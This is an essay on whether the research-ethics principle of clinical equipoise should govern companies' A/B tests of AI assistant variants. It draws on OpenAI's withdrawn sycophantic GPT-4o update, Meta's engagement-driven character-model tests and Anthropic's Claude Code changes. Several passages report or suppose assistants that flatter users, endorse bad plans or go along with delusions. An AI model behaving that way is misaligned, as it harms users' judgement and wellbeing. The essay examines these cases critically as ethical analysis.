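# Clinical Equipoise and the Ethics of Testing AI Model Variants on Users

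## How AI companies test model variants on their users

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users of a live product one of two or more versions and compares the results. Companies that offer AI assistants use these tests to choose between model variants, which are versions of an assistant that differ in training, settings or system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before every conversation). Clinical trials use the same statistical design, but they require experts to be genuinely uncertain which treatment is better, a state that research ethicists call equipoise. They also require rules for stopping early and informed consent from patients. A/B testing developed without these requirements at web companies, where engineers and product managers decide what to compare.

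### The parts of an experiment

A company that wants to know whether its assistant should praise users' ideas more warmly might randomly assign 5,000 users to the current model and 5,000 to a warmer variant. Each group, together with the version it receives, is an arm. The current model is the comparator, the version the variant is compared with. Engineers usually call its arm the control and the other arm the treatment. The company compares the arms on an outcome measure, such as the share of users who return within a week. If 60% return in the control arm and 63% in the treatment arm, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points, or a "lift" of 5% over the control. With 5,000 people in each arm, chance alone typically produces gaps of about one point, so a gap of three is probably real.

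Random assignment lets the company attribute that gap to the warmer style. If people had switched the style on themselves, those who did might already have been the keenest users, who would have come back more often under any model. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in their encyclopedia entry *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, report that Microsoft Office 365 customers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. Heavy use explains both facts, so the correlation doesn't show that crashes retain customers. Randomisation prevents this confounding by placing heavy and light users in both arms in roughly equal proportions.

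However, it does not make the comparison useful. In the example, the company learns that the warmer variant brings back more people than the current model, but not whether a blunter variant, or no assistant at all, would have been better for them, or whether their ideas deserved the praise. Kohavi and Longbotham describe how a poor outcome measure can mislead a search company. A worse search engine forces people to type more queries to find an answer, so a team that counted queries would prefer the worse engine. They recommend counting repeat visits instead, reasoning that people who find what they want come back.

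The method was routine well before today's AI assistants existed. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020), written by technology industry engineers and two medical researchers, reported that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft were running more than 20,000 experiments a year. A visitor to Google, Bing or LinkedIn took part in tens of them at once. A single test on those sites commonly reached over a million people, because such companies look for very small effects and detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many users. They also test nearly everything, because they have found that they are bad at predicting which changes will help. About two-thirds of promising ideas failed to improve the metric they were meant to improve, and in search 80 to 90% failed. This has some bearing on equipoise, because it suggests that a team's confidence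 in its new version is weak evidence that the version is better, even by the team's own measure.

### What OpenAI and Meta measure

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, because of sycophancy (an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests). In May 2025, after the withdrawal, OpenAI described its testing procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which lists four steps between a finished candidate model and its launch.

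Staff first test the candidate model offline, without involving users, on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff then talk to the model at length and judge whether it feels right, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations come next. At the time, these could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harms by a malicious user and high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, though mainly to track progress. Models that might be at the frontier of capability went through extra tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and internal and external testers attacked them to find weaknesses.

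OpenAI then gave the candidate to a small number of users in an A/B test. It said it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns, but it did not say how many users were included or how long the tests ran. These measures record what people like or do while using the product, not whether an answer was right or how the user fared afterwards. OpenAI itself concluded that its A/B tests had lacked the signals to reveal sycophancy in enough detail.

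OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, includes harmful manipulation among the risks it covers. This extends what the company assesses, but how it should choose the arms and outcome measures of an everyday test is a separate question.

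In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, a firm whose software runs A/B tests and "feature flags", switches that turn a feature on for selected users without a new release. *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B, Names Raji CTO of Applications* (Crouse, 2025) reported that OpenAI was paying in stock. OpenAI was already a customer. According to its announcement, *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), the platform had played "a central role in how we ship and learn quickly", and Statsig's founder would now head product engineering for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The $1.1 billion price suggests that OpenAI expects to test on users regularly as it develops its products.

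Meta has published the most detailed account of live tests on a conversational model. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe fifteen successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each update Meta typically gave 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one, and read the results after seven days. It judged success primarily by two measures of engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product:

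- Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged at all. If the periods are days, a user who chats on three of the seven scores 3/7, and Meta averages these scores over everyone in the arm.
- Depth is the total amount of engagement in an arm divided by the number of users who engaged at least once.

Meta reports both breadth and depth as lifts, calculated as 100 × (test ÷ control − 1). Of the eight versions it deployed after the public launch in July 2024, seven showed a positive lift. Version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%, while version 12 left breadth almost unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9%. Depth leaves out people who never engaged, so a variant that drove away casual users could raise the average among those who stayed without making anyone talk more. The loss of those users would show up in breadth, which is a good reason to report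 the two together.

Meta's tests made different kinds of comparisons. Some compared a new model with its predecessor. One compared a model that could generate images with a text-only model and found 1.7% more breadth with the image model. Another compared two training methods applied to the same starting model. The team also tracked refusals, tone and rule violations offline, and ran safety checks on each update before deployment. The purpose of the live tests, however, was to find out which version held users' attention better. Meta naturally wants to know this about a product it presents as entertainment and social connection, but it is much less clear that holding users' attention is a reasonable proxy for what is good for them.

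### Rollouts, side-by-side choices and opt-in trials

Companies expose users to new versions in several other ways, and press reports often call all of them "testing".

In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a growing share of users and watches for problems. The goal is to get the change to everyone safely, whereas the goal of an A/B test is to find out which version to keep. A rollout is also an A/B test if the company keeps a randomly chosen group on the old version over the same period and compares the two groups. Kohavi and colleagues describe experiments that begin with a small percentage of users and expand automatically if no key metric gets worse, and Microsoft Office began using controlled experiments as a safe way to deploy features.

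Anthropic learned in spring 2026 how hard it is to diagnose a problem without such a comparison. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about Claude Code, its coding assistant, to three changes:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default "reasoning effort", the setting that governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
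- On March 26 it shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. It fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to write more briefly, which lowered coding quality. It removed the instruction four days later.

Anthropic made changes to its assistant's behaviour that affected paying users for days or weeks, and none was an A/B test. Each change reached a different part of its traffic on a different schedule, and at first Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Keeping a random group of users on the old settings would have given it a like-for-like comparison. Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more users, for any change that might trade the model's intelligence for other benefits.

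In a side-by-side choice, one person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The person can tell the answers are being compared, and the result records only which text they preferred at that moment. Because the same person reads both answers, the method cannot show how weeks with one style would affect them. If the warm variant in the earlier example made people more confident in bad plans, they might well prefer it in side-by-side choices, and the results would not show the harm.

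In an opt-in trial, a company offers a model variant to users who volunteer. OpenAI said in 2025 that it planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase before some launches, for users who want to give direct feedback. Volunteers know what they are trying, which removes much of the ethical difficulty. But they differ from other users, and without random assignment among them a company cannot be sure what caused any change it sees. A company can solve this second problem by randomising the volunteers, roughly as a drug trial does.

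Companies can also tell all users about a change and let them refuse it. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, commenting on Hacker News as bcherny, wrote that Anthropic announced the change of default effort in a dialog that let users opt out, then displayed the setting the first few times a user opened the program. This kind of notice is easy to give for a named setting but harder for a variant that is only a little more agreeable, because users who are told about the difference may react to the announcement as well as to the model.

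### Two tests of Claude Code in 2026

One of the two tests that drew public objections concerned Claude Code's plan mode, in which the assistant writes a plan for the user to approve before it edits any code. A developer objected in a post titled *Do Not A/B Test My Workflow*. The test was of assistant behaviour, because a variant of plan mode changes what the assistant writes and therefore what the user has to read, correct and approve in the middle of paid work. A user given the less useful variant loses time or gets worse code, and may blame a bad day or a badly worded request.

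The second test was about price. *Anthropic (Briefly) Removes Claude Code From $20-A-Month "Pro" Subscription Plan* (Zitron, 2026) reported that on April 21, 2026, Anthropic's pricing pages stopped listing Claude Code under the $20 plan and showed it only on the Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month. A support page also dropped its reference to the Pro plan, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic manager hints that Pro and Max plans are outgrown*. Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, said on Twitter that this was a test on about 2% of new sign-ups and that existing subscribers were unaffected. According to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), he added that usage had changed fundamentally since the company designed its plans.

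Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, did not at first believe the 2% figure for the test's size, because everyone he had talked to was seeing the new price grid. Avasare then said that changing the public page and documentation had been a mistake, and Anthropic restored both within hours. Willison took this to mean that the test was still running but was now hidden from everyone outside it. The company had shown the treatment to people outside the treatment arm. This can spoil the data, and here it also harmed developers and teachers outside the 2%, who spent the day wondering whether to abandon the tool. Willison blamed a "testing" culture in which even a bad idea is considered worth trying because the results might be surprising.

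The price test got wide press coverage, but it is easier to judge because customers can see the price and decline to pay it, and both groups get the same model. Someone who receives a more flattering or persuasive variant has no such visible sign of what is being tested. The plan-mode case is therefore more relevant to the ethics of testing assistants, though its stakes were probably modest.

### A drug trial beside an A/B test

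| | Drug trial | A/B test of an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Investigators fix the arms, outcome measures and analysis in writing before the first patient enters | Good practice is to agree on one deciding metric beforehand; the plan usually stays inside the company |
| Ethics review | A committee must approve the trial before it starts | OpenAI's four steps include no outside ethics committee |
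| Consent | Each patient agrees after hearing the purpose and the risks | Users normally get no notice of the particular test |
| Independent monitoring | In many large trials, a committee outside the sponsor looks at interim results | The company's own staff and software watch the metrics |
| Time horizon | Often months or years | Usually one to a few weeks |

One advantage of A/B tests is that software can stop a damaging experiment far faster than any committee could. Kohavi and colleagues describe systems that recalculate results about every fifteen minutes and shut down such experiments automatically. But the software can react only to what it records, such as clicks, crashes, revenue and time spent. An assistant that slowly made its users lonelier or more certain of false beliefs would not trigger a shutdown, and over a week it might look like a success. A week-long test can show whether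 a button works but is probably too short to show how a companion affects someone's friendships.

The lack of outside review also has a reasonable defence. Kohavi and colleagues point out that even in hospitals, people may see evaluations of minor changes to usual care more as quality improvement than as research, and that randomising does not by itself turn an evaluation into research. A new reminder letter, for example, does not need the same review as a cancer trial. Many tests of AI assistants, such as those of a menu or loading speed, are surely just as minor. A test that varies how far the assistant will go along with a user's delusion is not minor, even though the same software runs both kinds of test.

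Kohavi and colleagues wrote to persuade medical researchers to borrow from technology companies, while Kohavi and Longbotham's entry for engineers takes an idea from medicine. They list equipoise among the concepts that bear on whether an online experiment is ethical, but do not work out what it would require of a company about to give half of a test group a more flattering assistant. Clinical trials are expected to have genuine uncertainty about which arm is better, rules for stopping early and informed consent. The question is which of these should govern tests of sycophancy, persuasion and effects on wellbeing.

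## What equipoise means

Research ethicists broadly agree that equipoise is uncertainty about which arm is better for the people in an experiment, but they disagree about who has to be uncertain and how uncertain they have to be. Because people use the word loosely, Dewar, Chevrier and colleagues (2023) interviewed 15 clinical researchers, 15 chairs of ethics boards and 15 philosophers about how they defined it, in *What do we talk about when we talk about “equipoise”?* The concept still affects trials. In 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services was planning a hepatitis B vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau until ethical concerns halted it. Those concerns centred on equipoise, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary*.

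The choice of definition would greatly affect what AI companies could test. The strictest definition would rule out almost every test, while the loosest would let a team test anything it felt unsure about, even if it was unsure only because it was badly informed.

### Fried's requirement and the uncertainty principle

The law professor Charles Fried brought the term into research ethics in his 1974 book *Medical Experimentation*. *Equipoise* (London, 2020) explains that Fried started from a doctor's loyalty to the individual patient. A doctor must do whatever best serves that patient's health, so they may leave the choice of treatment to chance only if they have no preference between the trial's arms, a state called individual equipoise.

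Fried meant a preference based on expected benefit, which is the size of each possible benefit or harm multiplied by its probability. London gives the example of two drugs that each have a 75% chance of helping, but drug A helps more when it works. If A adds eight months of good health and B adds six, the expected benefits are 6 months and 4.5 months, and the doctor must prescribe A. The doctor is in equipoise only if the two expected benefits are equal.

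Many British researchers have preferred a looser rule, the uncertainty principle. A doctor may enter a patient in a trial only if the doctor is substantially uncertain which treatment is best for that patient. A doctor who feels sure may not, even if the reasons are poor. The rule doesn't require an exact balance, and it has worked well as a simple entry test for large trials. Its weakness is that the doctor is the only judge, so a doctor who is uncertain because they haven't kept up with the research may still enroll patients. The same rule would let a product manager test a model variant on users if they were uncertain about it only because they had never read about sycophancy.

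### Freedman's objection and his replacement

In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Freedman (1987) argued that almost no trial could start or finish under Fried's definition. People design a trial of a new treatment only if they believe it is promising, and the early evidence that persuaded them has probably already given them a preference.

If the trial does start, its own results will soon upset the balance of evidence. Each pair of patients contributes equally to the statistical conclusion, so an investigator who feels uneasy about enrolling patients near the end, when the results have almost reached significance, should logically have felt the same after the first pair. Freedman also pointed to a breast cancer trial that failed because it could not recruit enough patients. The people who ran it traced much of the problem to investigators who already favoured one arm.

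He had other complaints about the idea of an exact balance:

- Treatments differ in several ways at once. If one lengthens life and the other has milder side effects, nobody can say that the two are exactly equal without a precise exchange rate between them.
- A doctor's impression depends on presentation. Two survival curves may look far apart on one scale and close together on another.
- A mere hunch is enough to upset the balance, however little evidence the doctor has for it.

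Freedman's replacement is clinical equipoise, an honest professional disagreement among expert clinicians about which treatment is better. He set two conditions for an ethical trial:

1. At the start, the expert community has no consensus about the merits of the treatments.
2. The design makes it reasonable to expect that a successful trial will resolve the disagreement.

An investigator can therefore strongly prefer treatment B and still run the trial, provided they recognise that competent and responsible colleagues prefer A. Freedman imagines an ethics committee asking the investigators whether they would want B for themselves or their families. They answer yes, and he thinks the trial can go ahead. In his view a preference has no ethical weight in medicine until it rests on public evidence that would convince other clinicians. (Whether anyone outside medicine has to accept that standard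 depends on why equipoise binds doctors in the first place.)

Clinical equipoise rules out some trials. Freedman's example for the first condition is Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy. No part of the expert community favoured it, so a trial would have been unethical however many supporters pressed for one. The second condition excludes "fastidious" trials, which are too artificial for their results to guide ordinary practice. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* describes Freedman's collective version as now dominant in ethical discussion.

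### Two communities of 100 experts

In *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023) chart a community's opinion by placing each expert on a scale from 0 to 100% according to their confidence that treatment A is better than treatment B. An expert at 0% is certain that B is better, and an expert at 50% has no preference.

Suppose two communities of 100 experts are judging whether treatment A is better than treatment B. In the undecided community, every expert puts the probability at 50%. In the split community, 50 experts put it at 90% and 50 put it at 10%, so the average is also 50%. Every doctor in the undecided community would tell a patient that they don't know which treatment is better. In the split community, a patient would get firm advice from any doctor, but a second doctor picked at random would contradict it about half the time.

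Under Fried's requirement, every doctor in the undecided community may randomise patients, but no doctor in the split one may. London calls this self-defeating. Forbidding the trial doesn't protect the split community's patients, who still receive different treatments depending on where they live, what their insurance covers or which doctor is on call, and it prevents anyone from learning which treatment is better.

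The two communities also react differently to evidence. Suppose early results come in that are twice as likely if A is better as they would be if B is better. By Bayes' rule, each expert should double their odds on A:

| | Before | Results twice as likely if A is better | Results ten times as likely if A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided community, all 100 | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| Split community, 50 who favour A | 90% | 95% | 99% |
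| Split community, 50 who favour B | 10% | 18% | 53% |

The weaker results give everyone in the undecided community a preference for A, but the split community stays split, because those who favour B change sides only when the results are more than nine times as likely if A is better as if B is. This is what Freedman meant when he called Fried's kind of equipoise fragile and his own robust.

London and colleagues use such charts to separate two purposes of clinical equipoise. One is concern for welfare: no participant should get a treatment that the experts agree is worse than another available one. They take this to require at least a "reasonable minority" of informed experts on each side of 50%. The other is social value, meaning that the trial should produce knowledge that improves care. A trial can satisfy the first and fail the second, depending on how opinion is distributed:

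- **Everyone close to 50%.** The experts may have good evidence that the treatments are equally good, in which case a trial harms nobody and teaches very little. Or they may know almost nothing, and then laboratory work or a small early study is a cheaper first step.
- **Opinion spread evenly from 0 to 100%.** A trial could be very valuable if it brought opinions closer together. But the experts probably hold many rival theories, so no single result is likely to persuade most of them.
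- **Two camps.** A trial protects its participants, because each of them gets something that a whole camp would recommend, and it may settle the dispute. The danger is that the camps have hardened. In 1970 a well-run trial strongly suggested that the diabetes drug tolbutamide was ineffective and possibly harmful, and many physicians did not believe it.
- **A skewed community.** Most experts mildly prefer the standard treatment and a few strongly prefer the new one. London and colleagues consider this the best time for a large trial, before many people have committed themselves. They think opinion on vemurafenib, a melanoma drug aimed at a particular mutation, probably looked like this early on. The standard drug, dacarbazine, offered only small survival benefits and was hard on patients.

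An even balance of opinion is therefore not the clearest case for a trial. However, the chart leaves some things out, such as whether an expert at 90% is nearly certain of a small benefit or hoping for an unlikely cure.

### How large a minority

*A partial defense of clinical equipoise* (Gelfand, 2019) supports a slightly modified version of Freedman's requirement. Gelfand had earlier criticized the requirement, arguing that its definition is ambiguous and that, on the best interpretation, it forbids too many trials, which was Freedman's objection to Fried.

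Freedman's wording could lead to trouble because it leaves unclear how much disagreement equipoise requires. He writes that equipoise exists when there is no consensus, and that it ends when no open-minded clinician who knew the results would still favour the losing treatment. Suppose early results move a community of 100 experts from a 50–50 split to 70–30 in favour of treatment A. If equipoise means a roughly even division, the trial has to stop while 30 experts are still prescribing B. If equipoise lasts until every open-minded expert is persuaded, one eccentric could justify a trial that the other 99 think harmful.

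*Rejoinder*, a contribution to a debate about trial design, gives a good reply to the demand that experts be evenly divided. Its example is a treatment that 40% of experts favour. If those experts may ethically give it to every patient they treat, it can't be unethical to give trial participants a chance of receiving it. But the same argument would work for 30% or 10%, so an ethics committee can't use it to decide how much expert support is enough.

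*A statistical framework for quantifying clinical equipoise for individual cases* reports a survey on how much expert disagreement a trial needs. Johnson and colleagues asked people across the UK how they would vote on a series of imaginary trials if they sat on an ethics committee. Fewer than 3% thought that a trial should go ahead once expert opinion was more lopsided than 80 to 20. A committee could adopt that threshold in advance, though a survey can't prove that it is morally right. London and colleagues leave open how large the minority of experts must be, and whether a few very confident experts should count for more than many lukewarm ones. They reply that committees apply "favourable risk/benefit" and "valid informed consent" every day, and that these are no easier to define precisely.

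### Gifford's objection

The philosopher Fred Gifford argued that clinical equipoise can't justify running a trial long enough to get statistically firm results. A doctor treating one patient has to choose now, on whatever evidence there is. A regulator deciding whether to approve a drug for a whole country can wait, and should want more evidence because a mistake would affect far more people. Gifford concluded that equipoise among doctors will end before the trial has produced the evidence the regulator needs.

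The last column of the table above illustrates his point. Once the results are ten times as likely if A is better, every expert in the split community favours A, so equipoise ends, but half of them are only 53% confident. They would choose A for a patient, but few would say the question was settled. The problem is worse in the undecided community, where even a trivial result ends equipoise for everyone at once.

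London and colleagues think Gifford is mistaken, for several reasons:

- Experts differ in how much evidence they want, and in what kind. Sceptics of a new treatment may hold out for longer than he assumes.
- Different effects show up at different times. A drug may quickly prove effective while experts still worry about a rare and fatal side effect, so they remain uncertain about it overall.
- Researchers can answer leftover questions with observational or animal studies, without randomising more patients.
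- There is no principled reason for doctors and regulators to demand different amounts of evidence.

*Revisiting Equipoise* (2007), a direct response to Gifford, also argues that his objections are unfounded and that there is no case for "pulling the plug" on clinical equipoise.

The first two replies show that equipoise often lasts longer than Gifford allows, but not that it always lasts long enough. The last reply is hard to accept when the two decisions differ so much in scale. Gifford seems right that agreement among experts and adequate evidence are different things, and that a trial can produce one without the other. The gap is probably smaller for an AI company than for a drug regulator, because the company can usually withdraw a model variant more easily than a regulator can reverse an approval. The company can therefore reasonably release a variant on weaker evidence, at least where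 the possible harms are reversible.

### Applying the definition to two model variants

In the earlier example, a variant praises users' ideas more warmly than the current model does. The team that built it probably thinks it is better. Equipoise can still exist under Freedman's definition, as long as experts honestly disagree about which of the two is better for users.

In a drug trial, the experts are the clinicians who treat the disease. London argues that equipoise also applies outside medicine, in fields such as economics and public health, and refers more generally to "experts in the relevant domain". For the warmer variant, these would presumably include psychologists who study feedback and advice, clinicians who see people with delusions or mania, and researchers who study how models behave. Knowing how the variant works doesn't make the engineers who trained it experts on how months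 of praise affect someone's judgement.

Clinical equipoise is hard to apply to a model variant because no outside expert has seen it. New drugs raise a similar problem, since at first only the manufacturer and a few investigators know much about them. Freedman's definition allows for this. He accepts disagreement that is "imminent" as well as present, and he judges whether equipoise has ended by what a clinician *informed of the results* would think. The test therefore depends partly on whether competent experts would disagree if they had the evidence.

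A company could find out by showing outside specialists a few hundred pairs of answers and its offline test results, under a confidentiality agreement, and asking each specialist for a number on the 0–100% scale. London suggests something similar for medical trials, in which experts who favour different treatments would each say whether their preferred one suits a particular patient. The panel would take time and would have to see unreleased work, which companies will dislike. It would be excessive for a change in button colour, but it seems a modest burden for a change in how an assistant responds to people in distress.

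Disagreement among staff is weaker evidence. It suggests that the question is open, but it does not amount to clinical equipoise by itself. If half of a team wanted the assistant to agree with users' delusions and every psychiatrist they consulted objected, there would be no equipoise, as with Laetrile. If a team were unanimous about a variant but outside experts were divided, Freedman would allow the test. The team's confidence is weak evidence anyway, because promising ideas often fail in online experiments.

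Staff may also be disagreeing about something other than what is good for users. Two product managers who argue over whether the warmer variant will "win" may be disagreeing only about whether it will bring more users back, which leaves open whether it is good for them. Both managers also work for a company that profits when users come back.

On the other hand, company staff may know more than anyone else about how people respond to an assistant, because only they have the data. A psychologist who has never read a long conversation with a chatbot could easily misjudge one. This is a fair reason to include staff among the experts, but not to rely on them alone, because Freedman gives no weight to evidence that the wider community can't examine. A company that wants its staff's judgement to count can share the data behind it.

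London's version of the test also covers options outside the experiment. An arm fails if experts agree that some other available option is better. Suppose a company compares two new variants that are both more flattering than last year's model. Experts might be evenly divided between the two but agree that last year's model was better for users. The two arms would then be in equipoise with each other, but both would fail London's test.

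He applies the test to each participant as well. Experts who disagree about what is best for most adults may all agree about a user in a manic episode, for whom enthusiastic praise of a plan to spend their savings could be disastrous. A drug trial can screen out patients for whom one arm is plainly wrong, but an A/B test that randomises all traffic includes everyone, and the company may not know which users are vulnerable.

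Freedman's second condition may be harder for companies to meet than his first. Some specialists might think that the warmer variant's encouragement helps people persevere with good ideas, while others think that it makes them overconfident in bad ones. If the company runs a one-week test and finds that more users return to the warmer variant, neither camp has a reason to change its mind, because both expected that result. The test began in equipoise but fails the second condition, because its design could not resolve the disagreement that justified it.

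### A softer version for A/B tests

*The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (Polonioli et al., 2023) proposes relaxing equipoise for companies. It defines equipoise as indifference between the statement "A is strictly more effective than B" and its negation, and treats it as another name for the uncertainty principle. The paper says that the medical definitions, taken literally, would substantially impede A/B testing. That is true of Fried's definition, which the paper's own closely resembles, but less true of Freedman's, which already allows for strong preferences on both sides.

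Their softened rule has a problem in its wording. As printed, an A/B test is unfair when two things are both true: there is "clear available evidence" that one version is better, and most users "would be indifferent" about which one they get. The second part seems to be the wrong way round:

| Clear evidence that one version is better? | Would most users be indifferent? | Rule as printed | Rule probably intended |
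|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Unfair | Acceptable |
| Yes | No | Acceptable | Unfair |
| No | Yes | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| No | No | Acceptable | Acceptable |

Under the printed rule, a test that nobody minds is unethical, but a test that gives half of the users a version they would object to, and that the company knows is worse, is acceptable. Polonioli and colleagues almost certainly meant that most users would *not* be indifferent. This correction fits the checklist at the end of their paper, where they tell companies to reserve A/B tests for cases of "genuine uncertainty" about the effects.

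The corrected rule is sensible for trivial changes. If a company knows that one shade of blue gets slightly more clicks and no user cares which shade they see, testing the two is harmless. London reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He applies the strict standard only to people's basic interests, meaning what they need to form and pursue plans for their own lives. For example, he would allow a placebo in a trial for baldness even though effective treatments exist.

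The rule works much less well for sycophancy. Users may not notice that an assistant is flattering them, or they may notice and like it. A company could then say that its users were indifferent to a variant that was making their decisions worse. The rule would need to depend on whether most people would mind which version they got if they knew that one was more likely to endorse a bad plan, and many probably would.

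A company that measures only engagement can also easily meet the "clear available evidence" standard, because it will rarely have clear evidence that a variant harms anyone. Polonioli and colleagues partly guard against this by advising companies to evaluate variants offline first, for both ethical and commercial reasons. But offline evaluation helps only if the company looks for the relevant harm. Otherwise, a company could keep its tests acceptable under the rule by not checking how they affect people.

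## Why equipoise binds doctors, and whether the reasons reach an AI company

Most writers on research ethics derive equipoise from what doctors owe their patients, so the rule may not apply to a company whose users are not patients. It would apply if the company owes its users something similar, or if equipoise has a basis that does not depend on being a doctor.

### The argument from the duty of care

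The philosopher Douglas MacKay states the standard argument formally in *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (2018), where "RCT" stands for randomised controlled trial. With its steps separated a little further, it runs:

1. A doctor who enrols a patient in a trial still owes that patient competent care.
2. A doctor who gives a patient a treatment that experts know to be worse than an available alternative does not provide competent care.
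3. In a randomised trial, chance may send any patient to any arm.
4. A doctor may therefore enrol a patient only if experts do not know any arm to be worse than an available alternative.

The conclusion is clinical equipoise. It follows from the premises, and the third premise only describes randomisation, so critics have attacked the first two.

The first premise covers only doctors, but economists, psychologists and public health researchers also randomise people. Suppose a psychiatrist and an economist each run a trial of the same two programmes for depressed people who have lost their jobs. If the equipoise requirement comes from the doctor's duty, only the psychiatrist has to meet it, although participants in both trials face the same risks. London finds this implausible because the ethics of a study depend on how it affects the people in it. His objection shows that the duty can't be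 the general basis for equipoise, but doctors may still have it.

The second premise is hard to state precisely because doctors don't always do what is best for a patient's health. For example, a surgeon may remove a healthy kidney from someone who wants to give it to a relative. London argues that if the duty of care forbids this, it is too paternalistic. If it lets patients accept some risk for a good cause, it no longer specifies how much risk is too much, and medical research is also a good cause.

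Trials also often include blood draws, lumbar punctures or biopsies that serve only to measure results. Experts agree that a medically unnecessary biopsy doesn't benefit the patient, so equipoise can't justify it. Some defenders of equipoise therefore require it only for the treatments in a trial. For the research procedures, they require that the risks be as small as possible and justified by the knowledge gained. This seems reasonable, but it concedes that a doctor may sometimes expose a patient to risk purely for other people's benefit. Critics ask why the same reasoning shouldn't extend to the treatments.

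### Miller and Brody's attack

In *A critique of clinical equipoise* (2003), Franklin Miller and Howard Brody rejected the first premise and argued that researchers should abandon clinical equipoise. They thought treatment and research need different ethics because a doctor treats a patient for that patient's sake, while an investigator tests a hypothesis to help future patients.

In *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007) they separated two ideas that equipoise runs together:

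- **The honest null hypothesis.** A trial needs a valuable question that nobody can yet answer.
- **No inferior treatment.** No patient should receive a treatment that experts know to be worse than the standard one.

Suppose nobody knows whether a new antidepressant works better than a placebo. Clinical equipoise still forbids a trial comparing the two, because effective antidepressants already exist and patients in the placebo arm would get something that experts know to be inferior. Miller and Brody think such a trial can be ethical, partly because depression comes and goes and many patients improve on a placebo. If a new drug does as well as an old one in a trial without a placebo arm, researchers can't tell whether both drugs worked or neither did.

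The distinction is useful for A/B tests, where an honest null hypothesis is very easy to find. A company has one if it can't predict whether a more flattering variant will bring more users back, but it may still know that the variant gives worse advice. A team that defends a test by saying it did not know how the results would turn out hasn't addressed whether it knew one variant was worse for users.

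Miller and Brody also object to randomisation itself. They think a doctor's central duty is to judge what is best for each patient, and that a doctor who hands out pills at random without knowing what is in them is no better than a dispensing machine. On their view, if the duty of care governed trials, it would forbid randomisation even between equally good treatments. This seems to go too far. If a doctor has considered the patient's case and still can't choose, choosing at random doesn't make the patient worse off. But they are right that treatments that are equally good on average may not be equally good for a particular patient, so a doctor has to consider the patient first.

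They also find the division into components incoherent. In one study, researchers leave depressed patients untreated for six weeks and scan their brains. In another, researchers give depressed patients a placebo for six weeks to test a new drug. Both groups risk getting worse without treatment. Under this division, the brain study may be acceptable if the knowledge is valuable enough, but the drug trial is not. Yet the placebo patients are arguably better off, since a placebo sometimes helps.

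Miller and Brody propose a rule against exploitation instead. Researchers may pursue the public good, but to protect participants, a study must have a valuable question, a sound design, fair selection, informed consent and a committee's approval. A risk that brings the participant no medical benefit must not be excessive, and the knowledge gained must justify it. Miller and Brody even accept studies that deliberately infect healthy volunteers, provided the infection clears up by itself or doctors can cure it.

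The word "excessive" makes the rule against exploitation hard to apply. An ethics committee has to weigh one person's risk against everybody else's gain, with little guidance on how. Clinical equipoise gives the committee a rough standard, which is whether a reasonable minority of experts would choose the treatment. Miller and Brody admit that their account of exploitation is still underdeveloped, and that non-exploitation "might in the end prove insufficient". They think a doctor running a trial may also have to give participants whatever medical benefit the protocol allows, which would bring back part of the duty of care.

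### Trust and equal concern

In *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003), Paul Miller and Charles Weijer defended the doctor's duty, which they describe as fiduciary. A fiduciary holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit, as a trustee does with a child's inheritance. Patients can't check most of what a doctor tells them, so they have to trust the doctor, and they don't stop trusting when the doctor suggests a trial. According to Schwab's *Determining Research through Underdetermined Treatment* (2004), Paul Miller and Weijer replied to Franklin Miller and Brody that even an ethics that puts consent first needs fiduciary duties to limit what consent can justify.

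Paul Miller and Weijer use the two versions of equipoise for different decisions. An ethics committee uses Freedman's to decide whether society may approve a trial, and a doctor uses Fried's to decide whether to offer it to a particular patient. According to London, their later work based the committee's role on citizens' trust in the state. It also relaxed the doctor's test, so that a doctor may offer the trial unless they think, on evidence that ought to convince colleagues, that enrolling the patient would be medically irresponsible.

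Schwab objects that patients bear the risk but have no say in either decision. He also doubts that the combination avoids the problem with Fried's version, since it still relies on one doctor's opinion. London adds that if two camps of experts each considered the other's treatment irresponsible, a committee could approve the trial but no doctor could enrol anyone, which would make the combination as self-defeating as Fried's rule.

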